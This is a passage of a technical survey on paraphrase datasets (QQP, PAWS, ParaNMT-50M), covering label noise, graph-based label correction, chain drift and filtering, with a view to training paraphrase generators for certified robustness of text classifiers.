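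Wrong negative labels do a generator very little harm, since they only remove usable examples. Wrong positive labels are more serious because a generator trained on them learns to change the meaning of a question. Le and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many there are. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 363,850 QQP pairs and used it to classify the remaining 40,431. They also wrote a rule that rejects a pair if the people, organisations and places named in its two questions do not match. BERT and the rule both rejected 182 of the remaining pairs that had a positive label. Five crowd workers then relabelled these pairs, and a majority judged that 150 were not duplicates.

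Le and colleagues repeated the process on two tenths of the training set, where the workers rejected 384 of 467 suspect pairs in one and 325 of 385 in the other. The rejected pairs make up 1.0% of the positive pairs in the smaller set and roughly 2.6% of those in the two tenths. Both percentages are minimums, because nobody rechecked the positives that BERT or the rule had accepted. The Sahara pair is one of these, since BERT had learned from QQP's own labels to accept it.

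Le and colleagues then changed 22,460 training labels automatically, about 6% of the total. If the rest of the training set was like the two tenths, only about 4,300 of these changes affected positive pairs that both BERT and the rule had rejected. The other four fifths simply took BERT's label, and the crowd workers checked none of those, so the 6% should not be read as a noise rate.

More recent work has measured disagreement between people instead of errors. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 QQP pairs that the same four annotators scored from −5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases). For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for 300 of these pairs. In those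 counts, two annotators gave the same pair the same score 28% of the time and scores more than three points apart 33% of the time.

Some of this comes from how people use the scale. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, noticed that one annotator gave 0 to most pairs that did not contradict each other, even unrelated ones, where others used negative scores. Calculating a noise rate from the scores would require a cut-off between paraphrase and non-paraphrase, and the annotators evidently disagree about where that lies. There still seems to be no up-to-date estimate of the share of wrong labels in QQP.

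### Checking labels against each other

Many QQP questions occur in several pairs, which makes it possible to find labeling errors without new annotators. If A duplicates B and B duplicates C, a negative label on A and C looks suspicious. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) applies this reasoning to the whole corpus.

They treat each question as a node in a graph and each labelled pair as an edge between two nodes. The edge is positive if the label is "duplicate" and negative otherwise. Mathematicians call this a signed graph, and first used it to generalise a theory from social psychology about personal relationships. Such a graph is balanced if the signs around every closed loop multiply to a positive number. For three questions that all have labels with each other, there are four possibilities:

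| Edges in the triangle | Product of signs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| three positive | positive | all three mean the same |
| one positive, two negative | positive | two mean the same and the other differs |
| three negative | negative | all three may differ, so Chen, Ji and Evans allow it |
| two positive, one negative | negative | the labels conflict |

Next, they assume that paraphrase is an equivalence relation. This means that every question is a paraphrase of itself, the relation holds in both directions, and it is transitive, so if A is a paraphrase of B and B is a paraphrase of C, then A is a paraphrase of C. All questions connected by positive edges, directly or through other questions, then form a cluster with a single meaning.

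Chen, Ji and Evans use the clusters to add labels. Any two questions in the same cluster become a positive pair, even if no annotator compared them. If a negative edge connects two clusters, every question in one forms a negative pair with every question in the other. This enlarged the training set from 363,846 to 584,876 pairs, a 60.7% increase, and raised the number of positive pairs from 134,378 to 220,890.

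They also use the clusters to correct labels. A negative edge between two questions in the same cluster is a conflict, and they flip it to positive. They found 88 such conflicts in the training data and 2 in the test data, about 0.02% of all labels. Shakeel and colleagues had earlier used a similar procedure, also keeping the positive label in every case, and found 214 conflicts in a training set only 6% larger, so the count seems to depend a good deal on the details of the procedure.

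Training on the enlarged and corrected data raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on the original test set from 90.4% to 91.0%. On a test set that Chen, Ji and Evans had enlarged and corrected in the same way, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 94.2%. This larger gain overstates the benefit, because many labels in that test set were inferred by assuming transitivity, which favors a classifier trained on the same assumption. Flipping the 88 training labels without adding any pairs raised accuracy on the enlarged test set to 93.5%, but slightly lowered it on the original one. So few labels among more than 360,000 can hardly explain that gain, and some other difference between the training runs may be responsible.

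### Are the flipped labels right?

When a triangle has two positive edges and one negative edge, the negative label may be wrong, one of the positive labels may be wrong, or the relation may not be transitive. Chen, Ji and Evans always change the negative label. They list all 90 pairs, so readers can check whether that was the right choice.

| Subject | One question | The other question | Same question? |
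|---|---|---|---|
| The sun | its "color" | its "colour" | yes |
| Trademarks | for a word "I made up" | for a word "you made up" | yes |
| Marriage | when people usually marry | why people marry | no |
| World domination | whether the US could achieve it | how the US could achieve it | no |
| Hamsters | whether they can eat carrot | whether they can eat honey | no |
| Superpowers | which one you would like | which one you would not want | no |
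| The Sahara | how it compares with other deserts | how it compares with the Thar Desert | no |

At least 20 of the 88 training pairs clearly need different answers, so their original negative labels were correct and flipping them added errors to the corpus.

"When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?" can only end up in one cluster if a positive label in the chain connecting them was wrong or if transitivity failed. The Sahara pair probably results from a wrong positive label. Le and colleagues give an example in which the Gobi and Dasht-e Kavir are interchangeable, and a link like that would put questions about different deserts in the same cluster.

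Transitivity can also fail when every label is defensible. Suppose someone asks "When and why do people get married?" An annotator who accepts the pair about first dates, where one question adds a second request, might well accept this question as a duplicate of both the "when" question and the "why" question. The compound question then connects two questions that share only their subject. This happens because annotators sometimes accepted pairs in which an answer to the first question would satisfy the second but not the reverse, and the method treats every positive label as holding in both directions.

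Changing one pair's label from negative to positive follows Quora's rule but makes the pair dangerous for a guarantee. The annotators gave a negative label to "Is pro wrestling fake?" and "Wwe is real fight?" (WWE is a wrestling company). A positive label is reasonable because the answer that the fights are staged satisfies both questions. But the two questions have opposite yes-or-no answers, so a set containing both would require a yes-or-no classifier to be over-invariant.

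Chen, Ji and Evans mention other options for future work, such as removing the conflicting pairs, inspecting them by hand, and treating other labels on the same questions as suspect. For a perturbation set, inspecting the chains makes the most sense, because there are only 90 conflicts and each may reveal a wrong positive label that a generator would otherwise learn from.

### Errors the graph cannot find

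A conflict can appear only where labels form a closed loop, so the method depends on questions that recur. Sharma and colleagues count 537,933 distinct questions, of which 111,780 (20.78%) appear in more than one pair. Their text gives this figure as 79.22%, but that is the share that appears only once.

The correction changes how much we can expect the method to find. About 426,000 questions appear only once, and a pair that contains such a question cannot be part of a loop. Each pair holds two questions, so at least 213,000 pairs, or 53% of the corpus, have labels that cannot be checked against others. If "What bird is this?" or "What is this bird?" occurs in no other pair, graph analysis cannot reveal that their negative label is wrong. MRPC is an extreme case. Its sentences seldom recur, and Shakeel and colleagues found no conflicts in it, despite its many contradictory positives.

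Even among recurring questions, a wrong positive label often causes no conflict. It may join two clusters that no annotator otherwise compared, and the signed-graph method then treats them as one. If one cluster has five questions and the other has six, a single wrong label produces 29 more wrong pairs. The method also never changes a positive label to a negative one, so it could not have corrected any of the 859 positive labels that Le and colleagues' crowd workers rejected.

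### Drift along chains

A user or an attacker might apply a generator repeatedly, feeding each reworded question back in to get more variety. After two rounds, the set contains every member of S(x′) for every x′ in S(x), and further rounds extend it in the same way. Each rewording may be acceptable on its own, but the meaning can drift a little further each time, as when Jia and colleagues' chains of similar words led from "good" to "terrible".

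If 2.6% of positive labels are wrong, the minimum implied by Le and colleagues' two tenths, and errors are independent, about 12% of five-link chains contain at least one wrong link. But the errors probably cluster, since questions about deserts and printers seem to follow templates in which only a name changes. Some chains would then have no wrong links, while others would have errors at almost every link.

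Shakeel and colleagues can limit the length of a chain by setting K, the maximum number of texts between its two ends. On a corpus of tweets, they got about 31,000 positive pairs, counting each pair in both orders, and 4 conflicts with K = 1. With no limit, they got about 95,000 pairs and 23 conflicts. They call unlimited chaining a "blunt instrument" for data like this, but still used it on QQP, whose text they consider clean. Chains can drift even when the text is clean, as they do between the well-written questions about when and why people marry.

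Training on an enlarged corpus carries the same risk as applying the generator repeatedly. The two ends of a long chain become an ordinary training pair, so the generator learns to go from one end to the other in a single step. The 86,500 extra positive pairs that Chen, Ji and Evans inferred are therefore less attractive for a perturbation set than for a duplicate detector. Anyone using them could start with K = 1 and have people read a sample.

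Applying the generator only once, and always to the original question, keeps S(x) from drifting, but the certificates can still form a chain. If x and its rewording x′ both have certificates, the classifier must give x the same answer as any rewording x″ of x′. If every question in a chain of rewordings from "when do people marry" to "why do people marry" had a certificate, the classifier would have to give both ends the same answer. If the classifier correctly tells them apart, at least one question in the chain must lack a certificate. A low share of certified questions could therefore partly be a sign that the classifier works.

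### Questions that appear in both training and test pairs

Recurring questions can also make a generator look better than it is. Wong and Kolter's coverage test searches the learned set for held-out examples, but a random split of QQP puts many of the same questions in both the training and held-out data. Questions that appear more than once fill about 47% of the question slots in the corpus's pairs. If 70% of the pairs go into training, at least a third of the questions in the held-out pairs should also appear in training. The generator may have learned to produce such a question word for word, so finding it in the learned set is weak evidence that the set covers rewordings nobody has written yet. A held-out pair may even follow from training pairs, as when the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) are in training and the test searches for C given A.

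Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers on a random split and a disjoint split, in which no question appears in more than one part. On the disjoint split, the accuracy of their neural networks was about 10% lower. The accuracy of a linear model that used sequences of up to three words fell from 78.8% to 65.9%, while always answering "not a duplicate" would have scored about 63%. Models based on decision trees, which used general features such as the number of shared words but not the words themselves, did equally well on both splits. The pairs in the disjoint split were therefore probably no harder. The other models had learned a good deal about particular words and questions that did not carry over.

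Sharma and colleagues prefer the random split because questions recur on Quora, which is reasonable for a duplicate detector. But a robustness guarantee needs coverage figures from a disjoint split, because an attacker can write a question that nobody has asked before. Their results don't show how large the difference between the two splits would be for a generator, which has to produce a whole question instead of choosing between two labels.

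The choice of split may also affect the size of the perturbation set, since Wong and Kolter's method takes the radius ε from held-out pairs. If many of the held-out questions also appeared in training, the radius will probably be too small, and the ball may leave out rewordings of new questions. A smaller ball is easier to certify, so the classifier would seem more robust even though its guarantee covered fewer rewordings.

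## PAWS: sentences that share their words but not always their meaning

"Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain exactly the same words but are different questions. QQP has few negative pairs like this. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words, and only 20% of them are negatives. A classifier trained on QQP can therefore do well by labeling pairs that share words as paraphrases. To expose this shortcut, they built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a corpus of 108,463 English pairs from Quora and Wikipedia. The two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, whether or not they mean the same thing.

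The bias extends to pairs that share only some words. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021) measured word overlap in QQP by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both questions by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.51 for positive pairs and 0.34 for negative pairs.

A generator trained only on positive pairs gets no examples of this contrast. A classifier trained on QQP is a poor check on the generator's outputs because it will accept almost any reordering, even one that changes the meaning.

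### Scores in 2019 and since

In 2019, BERT trained on QQP classified 90.5% of QQP's test pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the Quora pairs in PAWS. About 31% of those Quora pairs are positive, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have scored nearly as well. Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85.0% and left its QQP accuracy at 90.5%. A much simpler model that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs improved from 29.0% to 30.0% on the PAWS pairs.

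Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised BERT's score from 34.5% to 48.8% without any PAWS training data by training it a second time on the QQP pairs that a simple word-based model had never learned or had learned and then forgotten. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would still have scored higher, at about 69%.

Later results mostly come from PAWS-X, which consists of 2,000 Wikipedia pairs from PAWS and their translations into six languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reprints a score of 76.2% for GPT-4, apparently on the English pairs. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found that a small Llama 3 model was wrong on 33% to 45% of PAWS-X pairs, depending on the prompt. An even smaller model trained on PAWS was wrong on 15%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably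 do much better when given both sentences together. Some may also have been trained on the test pairs, since *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) lists the English part of PAWS-X among its training data.

Embedding models, which encode each sentence separately as a vector, still do poorly on PAWS-style pairs. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports 61.22 out of 100 on PAWS-X, compared with 95 to 98 on three other paraphrase tests. Its predecessor scored 59.99, according to *Gemini Embedding* (2025). A similarity threshold on such vectors is therefore a poor way to detect when a generator has swapped two names.

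### Swapping words and translating through German

Zhang and colleagues made their pairs in two ways. The first exchanges words within a sentence. Software tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The resulting list of tags is a template, and the program fills it from left to right with the sentence's own words, using each word once and only where its tag fits. In a sentence about flights from New York to Florida, either name can go in either place slot. A language model scores the partial sentences, and the program keeps the best 100 at each step. It then takes the highest-scoring complete sentence s′ that differs from the source s, and accepts it if

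LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3

where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the sentence. If these are natural logarithms, s′ can be up to about 20 times less probable than s. Only about 3% of candidates passed.

Hand-written rules then removed 99% of the pairs that only reorder a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A". This made the corpus more varied but also removed some of the safest rewordings a generator could learn.

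The second method is back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Zhang and colleagues took the five best German translations of each sentence and the five best English translations of each of those, giving up to 25 rewordings. They kept a rewording only if the cosine similarity between its word counts and the original's was at least 0.9. In a twenty-word sentence with no repeated words, this allows at most two words to be replaced.

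They also wanted changes in word order, which they measured with an inversion rate. If each word is linked to its match in the other sentence, the rate is the share of all pairs of links that cross. Six links make 15 pairs, so if nine pairs cross, the rate is 0.6. At least half of the sampled rewordings had to exceed 0.02, and the rest did not have to change the order at all. Even 0.02 is a low threshold, since moving one word past five others is enough to exceed it in a sentence of 21 words, about the average for the Wikipedia pairs.

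Zhang and colleagues used back-translation only on Wikipedia, because their translation models handled Quora questions poorly.

### Five raters and a rule for further labels

Annotators first read each swapped sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases. Back-translated pairs went straight to the raters.

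| Pairs | Number rated | Judged paraphrases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, swapped | 14,325 | 4,693 (33%) | 92.0% |
| Wikipedia, swapped | 47,290 | 5,725 (12%) | 94.7% |
| Wikipedia, back-translated | 26,897 | 25,521 (95%) | 94.8% |

Agreement here means the share of individual ratings that match the majority vote of the five raters. It cannot fall below 60%, since at least three raters always agree, so these figures are not comparable with the 84% agreement between MRPC's two judges.

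Zhang and colleagues then kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Agreement on the swapped pairs rose to 95.8% for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia, which implies that all five raters agreed on about 79% of the Quora pairs and about 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. One pair they dropped consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters said these were not paraphrases, although if one thing is different from another, the reverse is also true.

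The paper gives no written definition of a paraphrase, so the labels depend on what the raters took the word to mean. This matters less than it did for MRPC, because the sentences in each pair differ so little that the raters had less to interpret.

Because most swapped Wikipedia pairs are negative and most back-translated ones are positive, Zhang and colleagues inferred labels for more pairs to balance the two. Let s₁ be a source sentence, s₂ its swapped version and s₁′ its back-translation. If s₁ is a paraphrase of both, s₂ and s₁′ become a positive pair, and if it is a paraphrase of only one, they become a negative pair. If it is a paraphrase of neither, the rule gives no label, because two sentences that differ in meaning from a third may still be paraphrases of each other. The same rule applies to back-translations of s₂.

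The rule treats paraphrase as transitive, as the graph method for QQP does, but its chains have only two or three links, so the meaning is unlikely to change much. Raters judged 26,897 back-translated pairs, and only 13,250 of the swapped pairs that passed the agreement filter had a back-translation. So at least 25,000 of the 65,401 pairs in the final Wikipedia set, or nearly 39%, appear to have inferred labels, although Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PAWS* describes every pair in the set as having human judgements.

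Michail and colleagues tested the labels indirectly by replacing them with labels from Llama 3 and training a classifier on the result. Its average error over ten datasets rose from 27.5% to between 34% and 46%, which suggests that most of the original labels are good. They suspect that one negative pair, about 568 guns of the type wz. 1902 in the Polish inventory, is mislabelled. But the second sentence puts 568 Polish guns "in the inventory of wz. 1902", which makes the inventory belong to the gun type, so the negative label is defensible.

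### What a generator can copy

The final Quora set has 12,665 pairs, 31.3% of them positive, and the final Wikipedia set has 65,401, 44.2% of them positive. A generator can therefore train on about 4,000 positive pairs from Quora and 29,000 from Wikipedia. A separate file of 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs without back-translations adds about 2,900 more. The total number of positive pairs is roughly nine times MRPC's but under a quarter of QQP's.

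Nearly all the positives are reorderings and small substitutions. In one, "in 1953" moves from the end of a sentence about a touring team to the beginning. In another, Erikson "formed" a rock band in one sentence and "founded" it in the other. A third swaps "in Sweden" and "in 1947" and shortens "New York City" to "New York". Unlike MRPC's positives, these rarely add or drop a fact, because the similarity threshold leaves little room for it. *ParaFusion* (2024) rates the Wikipedia paraphrases significantly better than those in every other dataset it considers, but finds that their sentence structure could be more varied.

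A generator trained on PAWS could therefore learn to move phrases around, which synonym lists cannot do, but it would probably not learn to turn "one of the best films" into "few films are better".

About 8% of the training pairs are two identical sentences, because annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back into its source. If that share holds for the Wikipedia training set, nearly one in five positive pairs only trains the generator to copy its input. Copying is harmless, since S(x) should contain x anyway, but these pairs make the corpus look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the development and test sets. They also kept each Wikipedia source sentence in a single set, so a coverage test on the Wikipedia pairs avoids the problem of recurring questions in QQP.

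The positives don't show which reorderings change the meaning. A generator that has seen harmless exchanges of names, as in "Anna married Tom" and "Tom married Anna", may make the same exchange in "Anna sued Tom". The negatives do show this, but using them as ordinary training pairs would teach the generator to make changes that alter the meaning. *Fine-Grained Emotional Paraphrasing along Emotion Gradients* (2022) describes all 49,401 Wikipedia training pairs as input-output data for a paraphrase generator, although its total for QQP matches the number of positives alone. If it kept the PAWS negatives, more than half of its PAWS pairs differed in meaning.

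### The 656,000 automatically labelled pairs

PAWS also includes about 656,000 Wikipedia pairs that no human rated. Zhang and colleagues labelled every swapped pair negative and every back-translated pair positive, then combined them as before. Half of the pairs, about 328,000, are positive.

The rated pairs give an estimate of how often these labels are wrong. Raters rejected 5.1% of the back-translations, so about 17,000 of the automatic positives may differ in meaning. They accepted 12% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs, so a similar share of the automatic negatives may be paraphrases.

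This noise is tolerable for a classifier. Training BERT on the automatic labels first and the human labels afterwards raised its accuracy on the Wikipedia test set from 90.4% to 91.9%. A generator that defines the perturbation set for a guarantee should probably not be trained on the automatic positives, since it would also learn from pairs wrongly labeled as paraphrases.

The PAWS files are easy to mix up. *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) describes a paraphrase generator built on the language model BART and gives the size of PAWS as 751,450 rows. That is the exact total of the three Wikipedia files on Hugging Face, and 87% of those rows have automatic labels.

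### Negatives as a filter

A filter is a classifier f that reads an original sentence and a rewording and estimates the probability that they mean the same. Training it on both positives and negatives teaches it to tell harmless reorderings from harmful ones. One way to add it to a learned perturbation set is to define a new generator:

g_f(z, x) = g(z, x) if f(x, g(z, x)) ≥ τ, and x otherwise

If the filter's score falls below the threshold τ, the new generator returns the original sentence x. Every code still produces a sentence, so randomized smoothing works as before, and the set contains only x and rewordings that passed the filter. But if the filter rejects almost everything, the set contains little besides x, and certificates become easy to obtain but nearly useless, so one has to repeat the coverage test after adding the filter.

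The PAWS negatives are useful here because simple filters miss them. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a pair in which one sentence has Renzo Furlan beating Thomas Johansson in a tennis final and the other has Johansson beating Furlan by the same score. A measure of shared words rates the two as similar, but comparing who did what to whom distinguishes them. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tests a method based on answering questions about the sentences. On English PAWS-X, the method scored a randomly chosen paraphrase pair above a randomly chosen pair with changed meaning 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for BLEU, a translation measure that counts shared sequences of up to four words.

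Two filters may work better than one. Zhang and colleagues also tested DIIN, a small neural network that compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other. Of the 687 Wikipedia test pairs that BERT got wrong, DIIN got 280 right, which leaves 407 of 8,000 pairs that both models got wrong. Keeping a rewording only if both models accept it would let fewer errors into the set but would also reject more good rewordings.

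A filter trained only on PAWS has a serious weakness because it has never seen two sentences with clearly different content. Michail and colleagues tested such a classifier on sentence pairs that people had rated 3 or lower on a 0-to-5 similarity scale. It accepted 47% of them as paraphrases, while Llama 3 with the simplest prompt accepted 13%. Replacing a quarter of the PAWS negatives with randomly matched sentences lowered the classifier's acceptance rate only to 43%, and replacing three quarters raised it to 85%. With so many easy negatives, the classifier may have learned to accept any two sentences on the same subject. A PAWS filter therefore needs a second check for added, missing or changed facts.

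### Negatives as a contrastive penalty

The negatives can also shape the generator during training. In the Wikipedia set, many sources x have both a back-translation x⁺ with the same meaning and a swapped version x⁻ with a different one. One could add this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ · max(0, m + log p(x⁻ | x) − log p(x⁺ | x))

The penalty is zero when the generator makes the paraphrase at least eᵐ times as probable as the swapped sentence, and it grows as the ratio falls below eᵐ. The number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary objective.

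Indirect evidence suggests that close negatives like these help. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question were equivalent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the untrained encoder scored 0.679. Training on positive pairs alone lowered this to 0.650. Adding negatives from other questions gave 0.705, and adding wrong answers to the same question gave 0.759. *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) uses the negatives in PAWS-X in much the same way. But both papers train models to compare texts, and a model that generates text may respond differently.

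With Wong and Kolter's kind of generator, the penalty may not make a bad sentence x⁻ less probable, because their training objective gives only a lower bound on log p(x⁻ | x). The bound can fall just because the encoder has become worse at finding the codes that produce the sentence. Raising the bound for a good sentence avoids this problem, since the sentence's true log probability is always at least as high as the bound.

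Even an exact value would be an average over codes, so one code in the ball could still return the swapped sentence every time. For a worst-case guarantee, it would make more sense to search the ball for the code that makes x⁻ most probable and penalise that probability. This requires a search for every negative pair at each training step and covers only the kinds of swap found in the data.

### Between Quora and Wikipedia

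A filter used to certify a film review classifier would need to work on film reviews, which PAWS does not contain. Zhang and colleagues measured how well DIIN carries over between the two kinds of text in PAWS, Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Their score summarises the share of accepted pairs that are correct and the share of true paraphrases that the model accepts. Random guessing would score roughly the percentage of pairs that are paraphrases, which is about 31 for Quora and 44 for Wikipedia.

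| Training data | PAWS Quora pairs | PAWS Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|
| QQP alone | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| QQP and PAWS Quora pairs | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| QQP and PAWS Wikipedia pairs | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP, PAWS Wikipedia pairs and the extra swapped pairs | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| QQP and PAWS pairs from both sources | 87.0 | 93.4 |

A model trained on QQP alone does little better than guessing. Training on the other source helps considerably, but the model still scores about 20 points lower than one trained on the same source as the test data. A filter for film reviews would probably lose at least as much, since reviews don't closely resemble either source.

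The swapping program works on any text, so it could make new pairs from reviews. On Quora, 6,000 PAWS pairs were enough to raise the scores of DIIN and BERT from about 30 to 74. Each rating took about 24 seconds, so five ratings for each of 6,000 pairs would take about 200 hours. Skipping the raters and treating every swap as a negative would be risky without checking a sample, because raters judged 12% of the swaps on Wikipedia and 33% on Quora to be paraphrases.

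### Clues that predict the label without the meaning

A classifier can also score well on PAWS by relying on cues other than meaning. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, measured how many positions the first swapped word moves and divided this by the length of the longer sentence. In the Quora pairs, those with short moves tend to be labeled as paraphrases and those with long moves as non-paraphrases. The predictions of five language models trained on these pairs followed a similar pattern.

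This distance alone may add almost nothing to accuracy, even though it is related to the label. A simple classifier that saw only the distance was right 71.34% of the time, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% if the 677 test pairs have the same balance as the whole Quora set. The test pairs may have even fewer positives. The simple model that scored 29.0% after training on QQP probably called nearly every pair a paraphrase. If so, about 29% of the pairs are positives, and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 71%.

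On the Wikipedia pairs, BLEU scores paraphrases above pairs with changed meanings 70.5% of the time, even though it only counts matching word sequences. This is better evidence of a surface clue, because the ranking rate doesn't depend on the balance of labels. Back-translation probably leaves longer stretches of the original intact than word swapping does.

The trained language models reached 80% to 91% on the Quora pairs, so they must have learned more than distance. It is less clear whether they learned how word order affects meaning. Yu and Ettinger tested them on 410 pairs of mirror-image phrases, such as "law school" and "school law", and compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings. For most models, training on PAWS made the scores match the ratings slightly less well at many layers.

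A filter that relies on distance would be most likely to miss a short swap in a long sentence. If the names are swapped in "Anna beat Maria in the final of a tournament that ran for two weeks in June", each name moves only two positions in a sixteen-word sentence. Anyone using a PAWS-trained filter should test it separately on swaps like this, since it could fail on them and still have a good average score.

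## ParaNMT-50M: paraphrases made by machine translation

ParaNMT-50M has no human labels, whereas raters checked some, but not all, of the pairs in PAWS. A translation program wrote one sentence in every ParaNMT-50M pair. *PARANMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2017) describes about 51.4 million pairs of English sentences made this way, more than 300 times the number of positive pairs in QQP. With so many pairs, a user can discard most of them, but it is hard to decide which ones.

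### One Czech sentence, two English ones

Wieting and Gimpel started from CzEng, a parallel corpus in which each English sentence has a Czech counterpart. They used a neural translation system to translate the Czech sentences into English, then paired each translation with the English sentence already in the corpus. Because the Czech already existed, ParaNMT needed only one machine translation per pair, while the back-translations in PAWS needed two, into German and back.

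The system kept the 12 most probable partial translations at each step, and Wieting and Gimpel used only the highest-scoring complete one. ParaNMT therefore has one paraphrase per sentence, usually in fairly predictable wording. The system's training data also included CzEng, so it may sometimes have reproduced the memorized English sentence from the original pair, which would be as harmless as the identical pairs in PAWS.

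ParaNMT-50M uses Czech because of the CzEng corpus, not because of any property of the language. Wieting, Mallinson and Gimpel (2017), in *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext*, had tried the method on smaller corpora and found little difference between Czech, French and German. The kind of text mattered more. CzEng's sentences average 13 words, against 24 to 26 in the three alternatives, and their structures vary more. CzEng was also by far the largest corpus, and samples from it trained the best sentence embeddings. Training good embeddings requires pairs that are useful on average, which is a weaker requirement than that of a worst-case guarantee.

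### What a shared Czech sentence lets through

ParaNMT has no written labelling criterion, but its construction implies one. Two English sentences count as paraphrases if both render the same Czech sentence.

Sometimes the two sentences in a pair differ in meaning because the parallel corpus has matched an English sentence with the wrong Czech one. Even a perfect translation of the Czech may then be about something else. Wieting and Gimpel found many such misalignments among the pairs with the lowest similarity scores.

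The translation itself can also be wrong. *ParaAMR* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) compares several corpora on a question about paddling down a river, in which the speaker asks for the best place to "launch out of". In ParaNMT's version, the speaker wants to row and asks for the best place to swim.

The same pair has a subtler problem. "The river" becomes "a river", and Czech has no articles to tell the two apart. In another example from the paper, "approve this price" becomes "accept this award". The Czech word *cena* means both "price" and "prize", so the translation system had to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Pronouns can also change. Czech usually omits subject pronouns, and a present-tense verb doesn't show whether the subject is a man or a woman, so "he works in a bank" and "she works in a bank" can have the same Czech translation.

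These ambiguities are probably worse for a generator than random misalignments are. A generator has no pattern to learn from misaligned pairs, since nothing in the first sentence predicts the second. But if thousands of pairs swap "price" for "prize", or "he" for "she", it can learn the swap as a rule, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce it.

Human translators loosen the criterion further, especially in subtitles, where they have little room. Wieting and Gimpel's own illustrations of good pairs include some that a careful reader might reject:

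| English half | Machine translation of the Czech | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| "she doesn't have much of a case" | "as far as the case goes, she doesn't have much" | whether her argument is weak or she merely has little information |
| "i've taken out tons and tons of guys" | "i've done it to dozens of men" | the hint of killing, or of dating |
| "it's gonna be classic" | "yeah, sure. it's gonna be great" | the tone, which could now be sarcastic |

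A threat classifier could reasonably treat the two sentences about "guys" and "men" differently, and a sentiment classifier might do the same with the last pair. The scene in the film would make the speaker's meaning clear, but the corpus contains only the line.

### How noisy the pairs are

Wieting and Gimpel gave each pair a paraphrase score, which measures similarity and is mostly between 0 and 1, and sorted the scores into five bands. Two experts rated 100 pairs from each band. They gave the top rating to sentences with the same meaning, even if unimportant details differed. They gave the middle rating to rough equivalents in which some important information was missing or slightly different, and the lowest to sentences that were not equivalent. They also rated the grammar of the machine translation.

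| Paraphrase score | Pairs (millions) | Same meaning | Roughly equivalent | Not equivalent | Translations without grammatical errors | Shared three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 4.0 | 2% | 6% | 92% | 94% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 15% | 32% | 53% | 87% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 33% | 45% | 22% | 89% | 0.07 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 89% | 0.17 |
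| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 97% | 0.35 |

The last column gives the average number of three-word sequences that the two sentences share, divided by the number in whichever sentence has fewer.

Good grammar is almost no evidence that a pair is right. In the lowest band, 94 of the 100 translations had no errors, yet 92 of the pairs were not equivalent. This fits with misalignment as the main cause of bad pairs in this band, and a check for fluent English would let nearly all of them through.

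As in MRPC, the top rating is looser than mutual implication, because it permits differences in unimportant details.

### Choosing a cutoff

Multiplying the size of each band by its share of top-rated pairs estimates how many strong paraphrases the bands contain:

0.02 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 3.8 + 0.33 × 6.9 + 0.56 × 14.4 + 0.86 × 18.0 ≈ 26.5 million

This is 56% of the 47.1 million pairs in the table. Wieting and Gimpel report about 30 million. The bands leave out about 4.3 million of the corpus's 51.4 million pairs. Wieting and Gimpel may have applied the 56% to the whole corpus, which gives 28.9 million, and rounded up. For the corpus to contain 30 million strong pairs, about four fifths of the pairs outside the bands would have to be strong.

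Users who want cleaner data can keep only pairs above a chosen score. They can use the table to calculate the effect of cutoffs at the edges of the bands.

| Keep pairs scoring above | Pairs kept (millions) | Strong pairs kept (millions) | Strong share of what is kept | Share of all strong pairs kept | Average three-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cutoff | 47.1 | 26.5 | 56% | 100% | 0.20 |
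| 0.4 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 66% | 98% | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 73% | 89% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 86% | 58% | 0.35 |
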